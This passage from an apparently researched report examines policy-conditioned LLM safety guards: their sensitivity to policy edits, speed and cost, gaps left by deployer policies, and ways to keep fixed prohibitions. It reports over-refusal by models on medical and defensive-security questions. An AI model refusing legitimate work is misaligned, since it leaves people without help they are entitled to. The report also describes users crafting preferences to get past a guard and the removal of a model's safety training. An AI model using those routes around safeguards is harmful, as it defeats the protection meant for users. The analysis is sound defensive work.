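The ranking also changed when the team used a different policy. GPT-5.4-mini went from the least sensitive of the four smaller models (1.1% excess flip rate) to the most sensitive (6.1%), while Claude Haiku 4.5 improved from 3.6% to 0.5%. Deployers therefore need to test a guard with their own policy, and again after editing that policy. Even adding a version number or a review note might affect verdicts. After such additions, 2.5% to 10.5% of the smaller models' verdicts changed, mostly towards "unsafe",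 although these figures include background flips.

A deployer could start with 50 messages close to the boundary of its rules and write a second version of the policy that reverses the correct verdict for each one. It could then run every message under both versions to get a pair score, and repeat the unchanged prompts to estimate how much of the change in verdicts is random.

### Leftover ideas of harm

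Training can leave a guard with a tendency to flag certain kinds of content even when the policy allows them. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) tested guards on real posts from the social network Bluesky, using Bluesky's own policy. Guards designed to accept different policies caught most violations but flagged too many harmless posts. Llama Guard did worse than the general-purpose model from which Meta built it. These results fit that tendency but don't prove it, because a guard can also flag too much by misreading the policy.

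The deletion probes suggest that such leftovers, like a guard sometimes flagging discussion of drugs that the policy permits, are not a reliable backup for rules the deployer forgot to write. Without any policy, DynaGuard-8B flagged almost nothing, while LPG still flagged 55.5% of the violations it had caught with the full policy.

Neither result directly measures what would happen with the gravest harms. DynaBench consists largely of business rules, and an overgenerous refund isn't recognizably harmful without a returns policy. Sadhu and colleagues' cases depend on regulatory details such as account limits. A guard with an empty policy might still flag a request for help making a nerve agent, but these probes didn't test that.

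They do show that a guard can ignore a change that makes its policy more permissive and still miss violations when it has no policy. The harm-reduction charity can't assume that such a guard will allow its questions about doses just because the policy does. A provider also can't rely on the guard to enforce a fixed minimum, because it may stop doing so when the deployer leaves the policy blank.

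## Speed, cost and long policies

A guard can follow its policy well and still be too slow or expensive to run on every message. A policy-conditioned guard has to process the policy along with the message on every call, while a classifier that learned its rules in training processes only the message. With a 500-token policy and 50-token messages, about 91% of the guard's input is policy. At a million messages a day, it processes 500 million tokens of repeated policy text daily, or 10 billion if the policy is 10,000 tokens long.

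An LLM reads a policy fairly quickly because it processes input tokens together. Some servers store the model's internal state after it reads the policy and reuse it for the next message, which works if the policy comes first in the prompt and hasn't changed. Generating output is much slower because each new token needs another pass through the model. Li and colleagues timed Qwen3-4B at 238 milliseconds (ms) per case when it answered directly and 8,383 ms when it reasoned first, with nearly all of the extra time spent generating text.

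Timings from different teams are hard to compare. DynaGuard-4B's developers reported 11.6 ms per DynaBench conversation, but Li and colleagues measured 242 ms on their harder version of the test. Li's team ran one conversation at a time, while the developers probably processed many together.

### Leaving out the reasoning

The simplest remedy is to have the guard answer without writing out its reasoning first. Hoover and colleagues found that DynaGuard-8B lost only about 1.3 F1 points this way. That loss is worth accepting for a deployer with a few simple rules. Skipping the reasoning is riskier when rules have exceptions or numerical limits, because other models did much better on such rules with reasoning. Capital One's *AdaGuard* offers a compromise by learning which policies are worth reasoning about.

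Decision models don't generate text. Zentropi says that the cost of running CoPE-B-S1 stays roughly constant as a deployer adds policy questions, "controlling for prompt length". A long policy can still raise the cost, because the model has to process every rule.

### Reasoning without writing it down

Li and colleagues' Latent Policy Guardrail (LPG) keeps a reasoning stage but doesn't put it into words. Normally, an LLM computes a long list of numbers called a hidden state, uses it to choose a token, and takes that token as its next input. LPG skips the choice of a token. A small learned layer converts the hidden state directly into the next input:

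*e*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = Proj(*h*<sub>*t*</sub>),

where *h*<sub>*t*</sub> is the hidden state at position *t* and *e*<sub>*t*+1</sub> is the next input, called a latent token. Suppose LPG has the harm-reduction charity's policy and receives the question about what to charge for ten pills. It would work like this:

1. LPG reads the numbered rules and the message.
2. It produces four latent tokens, which training has shaped to represent what the user wants, including any aim hidden behind role play or a hypothetical.
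3. It produces six more, which represent the relevant rules and whether the message violates them.
4. It writes a short verdict in ordinary text, such as "unsafe, policy 1".

Nobody can write down the correct numbers for a latent token, so LPG learns them from a teacher model that reasons in text. Li and colleagues had Qwen3-32B write explanations for about 40,000 examples, with the correct verdict in front of it. The teacher learned to write out both stages of reasoning, and LPG then learned to imitate the teacher. Its training loss has four parts:

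*L* = λ<sub>out</sub>*L*<sub>out</sub> + λ<sub>distill</sub>*L*<sub>distill</sub> + λ<sub>explain</sub>*L*<sub>explain</sub> + λ<sub>ref</sub>*L*<sub>ref</sub>,

where each λ is a weight. *L*<sub>out</sub> penalises wrong verdicts. *L*<sub>distill</sub> penalises differences between LPG's hidden states and the teacher's, both at the end of each stage and at the point where the verdict begins. *L*<sub>explain</sub> requires the model to reconstruct a short summary of each stage from its latent tokens, which keeps them tied to the user's intent and the rules. *L*<sub>ref</sub> makes the model keep practising written reasoning so that it doesn't forget how. Matching the teacher at the start of the verdict mattered most. Without it, accuracy on GuardSet-X fell by nearly 20 points.

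On the harder version of DynaBench, more latent tokens improved accuracy but took longer:

| Reasoning before the verdict | Accuracy | Time per case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 68.1% | – |
| 10 latent tokens | 72.2% | 871 ms |
| Best result with more latent tokens | 73.5% | 1,344 ms |
| Written reasoning | 73.1% | about 4,200 ms |

LPG averaged 748 ms across DynaBench and GuardSet-X, about 11 times faster than Qwen3-4B with reasoning. Part of that gap exists because Qwen3-4B is a general-purpose model that writes at length. The table gives a fairer comparison: latent tokens were about five times faster than written reasoning, but accuracy was one point lower.

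LPG is still about three times slower than DynaGuard-4B, which averaged 232 ms on the same two benchmarks. LPG averaged 84.5% accuracy against DynaGuard's 70.2%, but it had been trained on other examples from both benchmarks, while DynaGuard had been trained only on examples from DynaBench. LPG gives no reasoning for a moderator to check. It does cite a rule, but Sadhu and colleagues found that it can cite the right rule without having applied it.

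### Choosing the relevant rules first

A guard handles a long policy faster if it reads only the part that applies. *Jev-Guard* describes a 2-billion-parameter decision model that checks AI agents' actions, with its policies arranged in a tree. The tree has 73 endpoints, or leaves, grouped under content, cybersecurity, privacy and legal compliance. At each fork, the guard reads short descriptions of the branches and picks a branch. When it reaches a leaf, it checks the action against that leaf's rules and a default policy.

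The judgment alone took a median of 58 ms. A model of the same size that wrote its answer as text took almost nine times as long and was about equally accurate. The full process averaged 240 ms, of which choosing the leaf took 88 ms, judging the action 71 ms and a separate permission check 75 ms. The permission check, which decides whether the agent may go ahead, doesn't read the leaf's rules, so editing a leaf changes the guard's diagnosis but not what the agent is allowed to do.

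The guard chose the right leaf in 93.1% of 1,000 test records, but the calling software made the choice much easier by telling it what kind of audit to carry out and, in almost half of the records, which law or company policy applied. Accuracy on cybersecurity was only 80%. In a separate test with 50 cybersecurity cases, adding a level of grouping to the tree reduced the number of correct choices from 40 to 22.

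If the guard takes a wrong branch, it never reads the rule that matters. It might judge a phishing email by rules about software bugs, and nothing later in the process sends it back to try another branch. The team measured the overall effect on 128 cases, 86 of which had a safe or unsafe label:

| Rules the guard reads | Accuracy on safe or unsafe | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One leaf, chosen through the tree | 66.3% | 205 ms |
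| One leaf, chosen from all 73 in a single step | 68.6% | 152 ms |
| The correct leaf, supplied by the team | 67.4% | 74 ms |
| All 73 leaves in one prompt | 79.1% | 725 ms |

Using the tree, the guard labeled 27 of 50 unsafe cases as safe and raised one false alarm on the 36 safe cases. With everything in one prompt, it missed 11 unsafe cases and raised seven false alarms. The difference in accuracy is uncertain with so few cases.

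Routing to the wrong leaf can't explain most of the tree's misses, because supplying the correct leaf barely helped. In legal compliance, the guard reached the right leaf in all 41 cases but got only 18 verdicts right, compared with 33 when it read the whole policy. The cause is unknown, but the other leaves may provide useful context, or a long list of prohibitions may make the guard more likely to flag content. A deployer should check the final verdicts as well as the routing.

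A guard can protect against a wrong choice by picking several policies. In *RePolicy*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter guard for AI agents. It first sees only the title and scope of each policy in a library, then requests the full text of up to five before writing its reasoning and verdict. Their library has 30 policies containing 358 clauses. If the guard requests three policies of average length, it reads about 36 clauses, a tenth of the total.

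The team trained the guard on more than 20,000 records of agents' behaviour, first with supervised learning and then with reinforcement learning that rewarded it for retrieving the right policy and reaching the right verdict. They shuffled the policies, changed their identifiers and added decoys. During reinforcement learning, the guard went from retrieving the right policy in 94.4% of cases to 98.5%. But the average number of policies it retrieved also rose, from 1.9 to 3.2, and the reward has no penalty for extra ones. Some of the improvement may come from retrieving more policies rather than choosing them better. The guard still chose decoys less than 1% of the time.

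Learning to choose policies also improved the verdicts. Average F1 over six agent benchmarks was 88.2, compared with 85.8 for a version trained without the selection step. When Jiang and colleagues expanded the library from 10 policies to 50, the guard found the right policy slightly less often (97.1% instead of 99.4%), but its F1 rose from 86.1 to 87.9. RePolicy assumes that some policy in the library applies and leaves missing and conflicting policies to future work.

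Another approach is to score every rule quickly, then check more closely the ones that seem most likely to have been broken. Pitis, Alamdari and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance*, built a 4-billion-parameter model that processes a conversation once and reuses the result to judge each rule separately. On one H100 graphics card, it checked a conversation of about 4,000 tokens against 100 rules in 0.28 seconds and against 1,000 rules in 1.81 seconds.

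On DynaBench, this model had an F1 of 88.5. When it selected the three rules most likely to have been broken and passed them to a larger model, Gemma 4 26B, the F1 rose to 94.6. Gemma scored 92.2 when it read all the rules, so the shorter list improved its accuracy. In every conversation that broke a rule, that rule was among the three selected.

This is a very good result, but the small model was trained on DynaBench's own training data, and GPT-5.4 rewrote the rules as simple yes-or-no questions in advance. Because the model judges each rule separately, it also can't handle a rule that cancels another, like the exceptions in *SafePyramid*.

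### Saving the slow guard for some messages

A deployer can also reduce the number of messages that reach the reasoning guard. OpenAI uses smaller, faster classifiers to decide which content its internal guard, Safety Reasoner, should assess. In some cases, it also runs Safety Reasoner asynchronously, so the user doesn't have to wait for the verdict and OpenAI can step in afterwards if the content is unsafe. That may be acceptable in a chat where a few seconds of exposure do little damage, but not for an agent about to delete a database, because the verdict could arrive after the data is gone.

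The reasoning guard can't catch a violation that the filter lets through, and filters can be wrong even when they are confident. Pitis and colleagues found that their fine-tuned 4-billion-parameter models passed 19% to 26% of violations on real calls about insurance benefits, usually with high confidence. Forwarding only the messages that the models were unsure about would have recovered few of these violations.

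The filter also has to cover the deployer's own rules. A filter that detects only standard harms would pass the Air Canada chatbot's polite answer about bereavement fares, so the answer would never reach the reasoning guard. A small policy-conditioned model is therefore a better first stage for business rules than a fixed-taxonomy guard. Its threshold also needs testing. Husain and Saha (2026) report in *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* that they have seen people use the default threshold of 0.50 without checking whether it suits their task.

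### A million messages a day

The price difference between the two stages can be large. Benchmark Heaven's *Jev-class models* (2026) lists a cost of $0.040 per 1,000 decisions for Jev and $0.242 for GPT-5.6 Luna, a general-purpose LLM, at low reasoning effort. These prices come from the site's own benchmark of 534 decisions, so a deployer with a longer policy would pay more. They are good enough for a rough example, with these assumptions:

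- The platform carries a million messages a day, and 1% of them (10,000) violate the policy.
- Jev checks every message and forwards the most suspicious ones to the LLM.
- The LLM catches 90% of the violations it sees and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless messages it sees.
- The filter forwards 95% of violations if it forwards a tenth of all messages, and 99% if it forwards three-tenths.

The accuracy figures are invented.

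| Messages sent to the LLM | Daily cost | Violations caught | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 1,000,000 | $242 | 9,000 | 9,900 |
| 300,000 | $113 | 8,910 | 2,901 |
| 100,000 | $64 | 8,550 | 905 |

Forwarding a tenth of the messages saves $178 a day, or about $65,000 a year, but misses an extra 450 violations a day. Forwarding three-tenths saves $129 a day and misses an extra 90. For most platforms the second option seems better, since the additional $48 a day catches 360 more violations. A filter saves money as long as it forwards less than about 83% of messages.

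The drop in false alarms may be worth more than the savings on computing, because moderators have to deal with each false alarm. But the drop is probably smaller than the table shows. The LLM is probably more likely to flag a harmless message if the filter has flagged it too, so it would wrongly flag more than 1% of the harmless messages it receives from the filter.

For deployers who run their own models, the cost depends on how many graphics cards they need. Qwen3-4B with reasoning takes 8,383 ms per message, so it would need 97 cards to process about a million messages a day if each card handled one message at a time. LPG would need nine. Processing messages in batches would reduce both numbers.

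### Written policy or trained classifier

If a rule rarely changes, a deployer with tens of thousands of good labelled examples may do better with a classifier trained on them than with a model that reads the policy. OpenAI found that such classifiers can still beat gpt-oss-safeguard, and suggests that training one may be worth the time for more complex risks. The classifier can also be small and fast, but the deployer needs labelled examples to train it and new labels when the rule changes.

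A game forum could start with a written rule about cheating, have moderators correct the guard's verdicts, and train a classifier once it has enough examples. The guard would then apply the written policy to new kinds of cheating until the forum had labeled examples of those too.

On ToxicChat, a set of real user queries to a chatbot, gpt-5-thinking had an F1 of 81.0, slightly above the two gpt-oss-safeguard models at 79.3 and 79.9. OpenAI still expects the safeguard models to be preferable for this kind of task because they are relatively small.

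In October 2026, ROOST and Musubi published a guide to choosing and combining open safety models. Ponak and colleagues summarise its advice on selection as four questions: how accurate a model is on the deployer's own policy, what it costs at the deployer's scale, how fast it is, and how easily the deployer can steer it when the policy changes. The guide also covers when to pass content from a small model to a larger one and when a single model is better. The questions are sensible, but the guide marked the launch of Musubi's own model, PolicyLM-1.7B.

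*Benchmarking AI decision models against traditional guardrails* (Geada, Misiura and Cyril, 2026) compares Jev with Red Hat's own guardrails on safety performance, cost and latency, so Red Hat also has an interest in the results. A company comparing its own product with a rival's can choose test data and settings that favour its product, even if it measures everything honestly. Deployers can avoid relying on either company by running the candidates on their own policy and labelled messages. ROOST and Musubi planned a workshop for 27 October where participants would test several models on a policy they already used and see where the models disagreed.

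## What happens when a deployer's policy leaves out or permits a harm

If a second-hand marketplace's policy bans only spam and stolen goods, a seller can threaten to kill a buyer without breaking any rule, and a guard that follows the policy should let the message through. The guard gives the same verdict whether the owner forgot about threats or left them to another system.

### Why following the policy is not enough

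One view is that some prohibitions should apply whatever the deployer writes. *Personalisation within bounds* (2023), a policy proposal for LLMs that adapt to their users, divides the rules into three tiers. Under the proposal, the model's provider must block content that is very likely to be illegal, such as terrorist material, written child sexual abuse material and threats of physical violence. The provider or the business that builds the application can add further rules. Users can then choose what they like within those limits, and a lower tier can never override a higher one. One reason for such a fixed minimum is that the victims of these harms usually had no say in the deployer's policy.

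The proposal doesn't settle what else belongs in the top tier. Laws also vary between countries, so even a fixed minimum may not be the same everywhere.

The other premise is that developers build a policy-conditioned guard so that its verdict depends on the policy. Inan and colleagues write that Llama Guard should take into account only the categories in its prompt. OpenAI writes that the developer using its guard "always decides what policy to use". *SafePyramid* goes further and expects a good guard to apply a new policy without relying on ideas of safety from its earlier training.

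These premises conflict. Let *H* be the content that the fixed minimum prohibits. A guard that supplies the minimum must satisfy

*f*(*P*, *x*) = violates, for every *x* in *H* and every policy *P*.

A guard that follows its policy perfectly satisfies

*f*(*P*, *x*) = violates, exactly when *P* prohibits *x*.

Let *x* be the death threat and *P* the marketplace's policy. The fixed minimum requires a guard to return "violates". But *P* doesn't prohibit threats, so the perfect guard returns "allowed". This one case shows that no guard can meet both conditions for every policy a deployer might write.

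A guard working alone can't be relied on to catch harms that the deployer's policy leaves out or permits. This limit doesn't apply if the provider restricts which policies the guard accepts or adds a separate check. Better training doesn't help, because it makes the guard follow the written policy more closely. Today's guards follow it imperfectly, and what they retain from earlier training about harm may lead them to flag some of what a policy omits, but not reliably.

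Even a guard that never made a mistake would leave the marketplace's problem unsolved, and computability theory shows that no such guard is possible for some policies. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) proves that, for an LLM that can produce any text, a guard can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if some algorithm can decide whether any given text violates the policy. No such algorithm exists for some policies, such as a ban on programs that would do something harmful when run. The proof doesn't show how often guards make mistakes in practice, but it is a reason to define a fixed minimum as a rule that the deployer can't remove and that a guard enforces with some rate of error, rather than as a rule that never fails.

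### Six ways to lose protection

Deployers can lose protection through small and quite ordinary decisions. The policies in this table are invented.

| What goes wrong | Policy | What the guard lets through |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A forgotten category | "Block spam and offers of stolen goods." | A death threat |
| A narrow definition | "Block threats, meaning statements that the writer will kill someone." | "Pay up or I'll break your legs." |
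| An exception that swallows the rule | "Block instructions for making explosives, unless the user says they are for research." | The instructions, for anyone who mentions research |
| A high threshold | "Block threats of violence", with a threshold of 0.9 | A veiled threat that scores 0.8 |
| An old policy | "Block offers to sell heroin, cocaine or MDMA." | An offer to sell a newer synthetic opioid |
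| A user's preferences | "Allow anything in this user's saved preferences." | Advice on self-harm, if the user has asked for it |

When OpenAI prepared its safety policies for teenagers, it found that even experienced teams often struggle to turn broad goals into precise rules, which can lead to gaps in protection and filters that block too much. *ConsisGuard* (2026), which describes a guard that reasons from written safety rules, warns that incomplete or ambiguous policies can still cause failures.

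A demonstration by the hosting company OctoAI, *Using Llama Guard to moderate text*, seems to show the effect of a missing category. The first Llama Guard labels "How can I make crystal meth?" unsafe under the category for controlled substances. After OctoAI deletes that category and resubmits the question, the guard labels it "safe". OctoAI comments that this "might not be a great policy" but shows how flexible the guard is.

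The printed code shows that OctoAI also changed the question's label from "User" in the first run to "Agent" in the second, although the instructions still tell the guard to judge the user's messages. The second conversation therefore contains no user message, which alone could explain the "safe" verdict. The result fits Llama Guard's training, in which removing a violated category changed the correct label to "safe". But in the cleaner deletion tests on DynaGuard-8B and LPG, most verdicts stayed the same. A deployer who deletes a category can't be sure whether the guard will keep enforcing it.

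The exception for research fails because the guard's only evidence that it applies is the user's own claim. An exception for staff is safer if the deployer's software checks who has logged in and includes the user's identity in the guard's input.

A high threshold can let through severe content as well as mild content. Google's *Safety settings*, a guide to the filters on its Gemini models, explains that they block content based on how likely it is to be unsafe, not how severe it is. In its example, "The robot punched me" might get a higher probability of being unsafe than "The robot slashed me up", although many people would consider the second more severe. A deployer who raises the threshold to reduce false alarms may therefore let through some severe content that the guard is unsure about. Deployers can also raise the threshold by accident, for example by misreading the OpenGuardrails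 setting called "high".

Outdated policies weaken one of the main arguments for this kind of guard. OpenAI recommends gpt-oss-safeguard for harms that are new or changing, because a developer can edit a policy faster than anyone can retrain a classifier, but this only helps if someone edits the policy. When a provider retrains a fixed-taxonomy guard to cover a new drug, every deployer who installs the update gets the new rule. Updating a policy-conditioned guard doesn't change the deployer's policy, so the list of drugs in it can still be ten years old.

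### When the user's preferences become rules

A personalised assistant adapts to its user, for instance by keeping notes on what they like to talk about. Users of a companion app might complain that the guard keeps interrupting their stories, and the developer might respond by copying each user's saved preferences into the guard's policy, so that it stops blocking what the assistant has learned to write. Suppose one user had saved the line "Be open with me about self-harm and never mention helplines" months earlier. That line already influenced the assistant's replies, and the guard would now also use it as a rule for judging them.

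The guard now computes *f*(*P* + *u*, *x*), where *u* is the user's preferences. A second check is useful mainly because it fails on different messages from the first, and adding *u* can make the guard fail on the same messages as the assistant, even though its weights haven't changed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the assistant gives a harmful answer to 10% of requests for methods of self-harm, and the guard misses 10% of those answers. If the failures are independent, 1% of the requests result in a harmful answer reaching the user. If *u* leads both models to allow such answers, nearly all of them could reach the user.

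Users could also write preferences specifically to get past the guard. In *Controllable Safety Alignment*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2024) trained an assistant to follow a "safety config", a written description of what it may and may not say. To prevent misuse, they propose that only authorised people, such as a company's safety experts, be able to submit a config. The provider would review it and make any necessary changes, and ordinary users would never have direct access to the setting. They warn that people could otherwise use configs to bypass ethical limits.

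Preferences that only add restrictions are much less worrying. Someone recovering from alcoholism might want the guard to block any talk of drinking, which doesn't remove a protection from anyone.

### Good reasons for permissive policies

Many policies that look lax are right for the product. One of Zhang and colleagues' configs, for a game studio, allows slurs, threats and bloody fights but not severed limbs. Another, for a public prosecutor, allows discussion of bias in how offenders choose their victims. Zhang and colleagues gave a standard Llama model that config and five worked examples, then asked why the targets in a case might all be male college students of colour. The model refused because the answer "could be used to discriminate". A prosecutor might need that answer to recognise a hate crime.

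Hoover and colleagues argue that a news service's assistant should be free to discuss violence in the articles it retrieves, but shouldn't help anyone plan violence. A moderation team's tool for sorting reported posts needs even more freedom, because it has to process the slurs and threats that people report. Staff who run harassment training also need to recognise many forms of discriminatory language.

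Local laws and customs can also call for stricter or looser rules. Zhang and colleagues' config for a book publisher in Arab and Islamic regions prohibits alcoholic drinks. When a user asked for a story about someone opening a bar, their assistant wrote about a place that served juice, coffee and tea. *SingGuard* gives regional constraints as one reason to let operators change the guard's rules. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) describes another guard with built-in categories, which lets operators extend or narrow those categories and define new ones. Operators can have good reasons to narrow a category, but they can also do so by mistake.

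### The harm done by wrongful blocking

Blocking a message isn't always safe. Under the first Llama Guard's taxonomy, when someone expresses an intent to harm themselves, any reply without links to health resources counts as a violation, "even if entirely supportive". That rule may be sensible for a general chatbot, but at a counselling service it could lead the guard to block the service's own supportive replies. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of how users and mental health professionals experience refusals, raises the concern that a badly designed refusal can add to a person's distress or make it harder for them to get care.

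In medicine, a broad block can make a capable model almost useless for some tasks. Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's model on eight benchmarks in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*. On the six where refusals were common, it refused between 8.0% and 99.4% of the questions. The highest rate was on RareBench, which gives a model a patient's symptoms and asks for the ten most likely rare diseases. Fable 5 refused 1,115 of the 1,122 cases, while GPT-5 and two earlier Claude models refused none. Fable 5 also refused 17.4% of MedQA, which has questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Rewording the RareBench prompt more neutrally recovered only 9.3% of the refused cases, so a doctor could rarely get an answer that way.

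Okonkwo and colleagues could not determine the cause from outside, but Anthropic's account suggests that its safety classifiers are the likely explanation. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. It expected many false positives and accepted them because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. Anthropic planned for a less capable model to answer the blocked requests, but when Okonkwo and colleagues ran their tests through Anthropic's programming interface, the blocked requests came back as refusals.

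These tests date from July 2026, before Anthropic revised the safeguards. Results were much better on other medical subjects. In *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), which tested 20 models on 610 conversations about mental health, Fable 5 refused three, Claude Opus 5 refused ten, and the other models refused none. Anthropic asks users to report wrongly blocked requests, and plans to consider wider access for biology research and defensive security.

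Security workers have a similar problem, because they use the same vocabulary as attackers. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 requests from a competition in which students defend computer systems against professional attackers. All the requests were legitimate, but three assistants refused 12.2% of them overall, and 43.8% of those about making a system harder to attack. Saying that the work was authorised seemed to make refusals more likely. When the researchers removed such statements, the refusal rate on the same tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%.

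The assistants date from 2024, and Campbell and colleagues counted vague or evasive help as a refusal, so the figures are a poor guide to current models. But the figures support letting deployers write policies. An assistant has little reason to believe a stranger who claims to be on the defending team, since attackers make the same claim. The company that runs a security tool knows who its users are and can write a policy for them.

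Amer and colleagues make the general point that a filter's safety depends partly on what it withholds. For example, a filter on a security tool might block an unfamiliar idea that someone needed to spot a vulnerability. They don't claim to have found a filter that did this, but the possibility is a reason not to treat every extra block as a gain in safety.

Most of these permissive policies are compatible with a short fixed minimum. A game studio that wants bloody fights doesn't need child sexual abuse material, and a newspaper can discuss an attack without helping anyone carry one out. Biology and security are harder, because a researcher and an attacker may ask the same question. A broad fixed minimum in these areas will block legitimate work, and deployers can't override it in their own policies.

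### Deployers who could switch the guard off

A deployer who runs a guard on their own machines can ignore its output. OpenAI lets developers decide how, "if at all", to use gpt-oss-safeguard's conclusions. A permanent rule built into such a guard would not stop someone who wants to host illegal material, because they would delete the guard. *Personalisation within bounds* accepts that openly released models make its tiers hard to enforce.

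This is a good objection for hostile deployers with open weights, but it matters much less for careless ones. The marketplace installed a guard because it wanted protection, and its owner would probably welcome a built-in rule against death threats. Careless deployers are probably also far more common than hostile ones, though this is a guess.

Hostile deployers are a bigger concern on a hosted service, where the provider runs the guard and the deployer supplies only the policy. A deployer who can't remove the guard can still write a policy that permits what they want to do.

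### An assistant that refuses anyway

A gap in the guard's policy does no harm if the assistant itself refuses the request. Google's guide offers some support for this view, since the adjustable filters on recent Gemini models are off by default, which Google attributes to "the model's inherent safety". In a general chatbot built on a well-trained model, the assistant's refusals probably cover many such gaps.

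But on the marketplace, people write to each other and there is no assistant to refuse anything. Where there is an assistant, customising it may remove its refusals. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to remove its safety training so that it would write unsafe examples for their data. They then trained an assistant that takes its limits from a written config, so it may help with a harm that the config permits. If a deployer pastes the same text into the guard's policy, the guard will permit that harm too.

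*Aletheia* (2026) describes a diagnostic tool for clinics with few resources. A small fine-tuned model will ordinarily answer when asked for the dose of an antibiotic for a 3 kg newborn, and a wrong number could be extremely dangerous. The tool therefore screens the question with ordinary code before the model runs, instead of relying on an instruction in the prompt, on the principle that a safety property that must hold "belongs in the software around the model". Google also doesn't rely on the assistant's training alone for the worst harms. Developers who build on Gemini can't turn off its protections against content that endangers children.

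### Contracts and the law

Deployers are subject to the law whatever their guard does, and a provider can set terms of use. *Personalisation within bounds* assumes that companies will either act responsibly or be forced to by regulation. Legal liability gives deployers a good reason to write their policies carefully, and it may deter some from permitting a harm on purpose.

The law can't block a message, however. The tribunal held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's answer, but only after Jake Moffatt had paid for his flights. Compensation worked reasonably well there because the loss was a few hundred dollars, but it is a much poorer remedy when someone carries out a threat. The law also has less effect on deployers who don't realise that a category is missing from their policy. Amer and colleagues argue that the people who oversee a system need enough information, time and authority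 to change it, and that blaming someone after a failure doesn't show that they had all three.

### Gaps in fixed taxonomies

Guards with fixed categories miss harms too, such as cheating in a video game or a false promise of a refund. A deployer that switched to fixed categories for safety might get less protection overall, especially against harms specific to its business.

This is a strong argument against the view that fixed-taxonomy guards are safer in general. But a policy-conditioned guard still can't guarantee a fixed minimum of protection, because a deployer can accidentally remove a prohibition from its policy.

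The two kinds of gap also differ in who can find and fix them. Everyone who uses the same fixed-taxonomy guard has the same missing categories, so one researcher can discover a gap and the provider can fix it for all of them, though this may take months. With a policy-conditioned guard, each deployer has its own gaps. The marketplace could add a rule against threats within minutes of the first complaint, but until then its owner may be the only person who can notice that the rule is missing.

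## Ways to keep fixed prohibitions under a deployer's rules

Because the marketplace owner forgot to prohibit threats, a guard that follows the owner's policy may let them through. Ant Group's *SingGuard* paper warns that "uncovered risks may still be labeled safe". A provider that hosts the guard or the product's underlying model can add a minimum set of prohibitions that applies whatever the deployer writes, and there are four main ways to do this.

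| Design | Provider controls | Deployer controls | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A separate fixed classifier | The classifier, its categories and its threshold | The policy of a second guard | In use |
| Provider rules above the deployer's in one prompt | The higher-ranking rules | The lower-ranking rules | OpenAI trained a guard for it, but has only tested part of it |
| Loosening only with approval | The defaults, and who may weaken them | Stricter settings, and slightly looser ones | In use |
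| Checks on policy edits | The conditions that an edit must meet | The edit | In use for settings, a proposal for written rules |

### Blocking when either classifier flags a message

The simplest design runs a fixed classifier *F* beside the deployer's guard *G*:

block *x* if *F*(*x*) = 1 or *G*(*P*, *x*) = 1.

The policy *P* appears only in the second condition. If *F*(*x*) = 1, the first condition holds and the system blocks *x*, whether the policy permits it, forgets it or is blank. No policy can therefore unblock what *F* blocks. The deployer can make the system stricter by adding rules to *P*, but can never make it looser than *F*. (Staged filtering, which saves money, does the opposite, because it blocks a message only if both models find it suspicious.)

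The guarantee covers only the messages that *F* flags, and *F* makes mistakes. Suppose *F* misses 10% of death threats and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless messages, while *G*, with a policy that prohibits threats, misses 20% and wrongly flags 2%. If their errors are independent, both miss a threat 0.10 × 0.20 = 2% of the time, and the system wrongly blocks 1 − 0.995 × 0.98, or about 2.5%, of harmless messages. If the owner leaves threats out of the policy, *G* stops catching them. *F* still stops 90% of threats, so the system misses 10%, five times as many as before.

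In practice the errors are rarely independent, because some messages are hard for any classifier. A seller might make the threat in slang, or in a language that neither training set covered well. The two classifiers may also share a base model, some training data or a narrow definition of a threat. This table splits the same overall error rates between two kinds of threat, with invented numbers:

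| Kind of threat | Share of all threats | *F* misses | *G* misses | Both miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 90% | 2% | 12% | 0.2% |
| Coded | 10% | 82% | 92% | 75% |
| All | 100% | 10% | 20% | 7.8% |

The system now misses almost four times as many threats as in the first calculation, although neither classifier has become worse. In the most extreme case, *G* would miss every threat that *F* misses, so the system would miss 10% of threats and the deployer's rule would add no protection against them.

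Checks that work in different ways are less likely to miss the same content. OpenAI compares uploaded images with digital fingerprints of known child sexual abuse material, a technique called hash matching, and also runs a classifier from the child-safety organisation Thorn. Hash matching can't find images that nobody has identified before, but the classifier can catch some of them.

A false alarm rate of 0.5% is a bigger problem for *F* than it sounds, because prohibited messages are rare. If ten messages in a million are death threats, *F* catches nine of them and wrongly blocks about 5,000 harmless messages. Editing *P* doesn't change *F*, so the deployer can't fix these errors that way, though it also can't remove the protection by accident.

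### Fixed filters at Google, OpenAI and Amazon

Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* describes two layers of protection for apps built on Gemini. The first covers severe harms, such as child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons. It applies to every prompt and response, and developers can't change it or turn it off. The second consists of adjustable filters for harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content and dangerous content. Developers choose how strict these filters are, but Google writes the definitions, so a developer couldn't use them to enforce its own rule on a topic such as bereavement fares.

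Google is less clear about how the first layer works. The guide lists two filters that developers can't adjust, one for child sexual abuse material and other prohibited content, and one for sensitive personal data such as account numbers. *Safety and content filters*, Google's guide for cloud customers, lists the same two and explains that the "prohibited content" label usually means child sexual abuse material. Neither guide names a separate filter for weapons or cyberattacks. Protection against those may come partly from Gemini's own training, which would be a weaker guarantee than a separate classifier.

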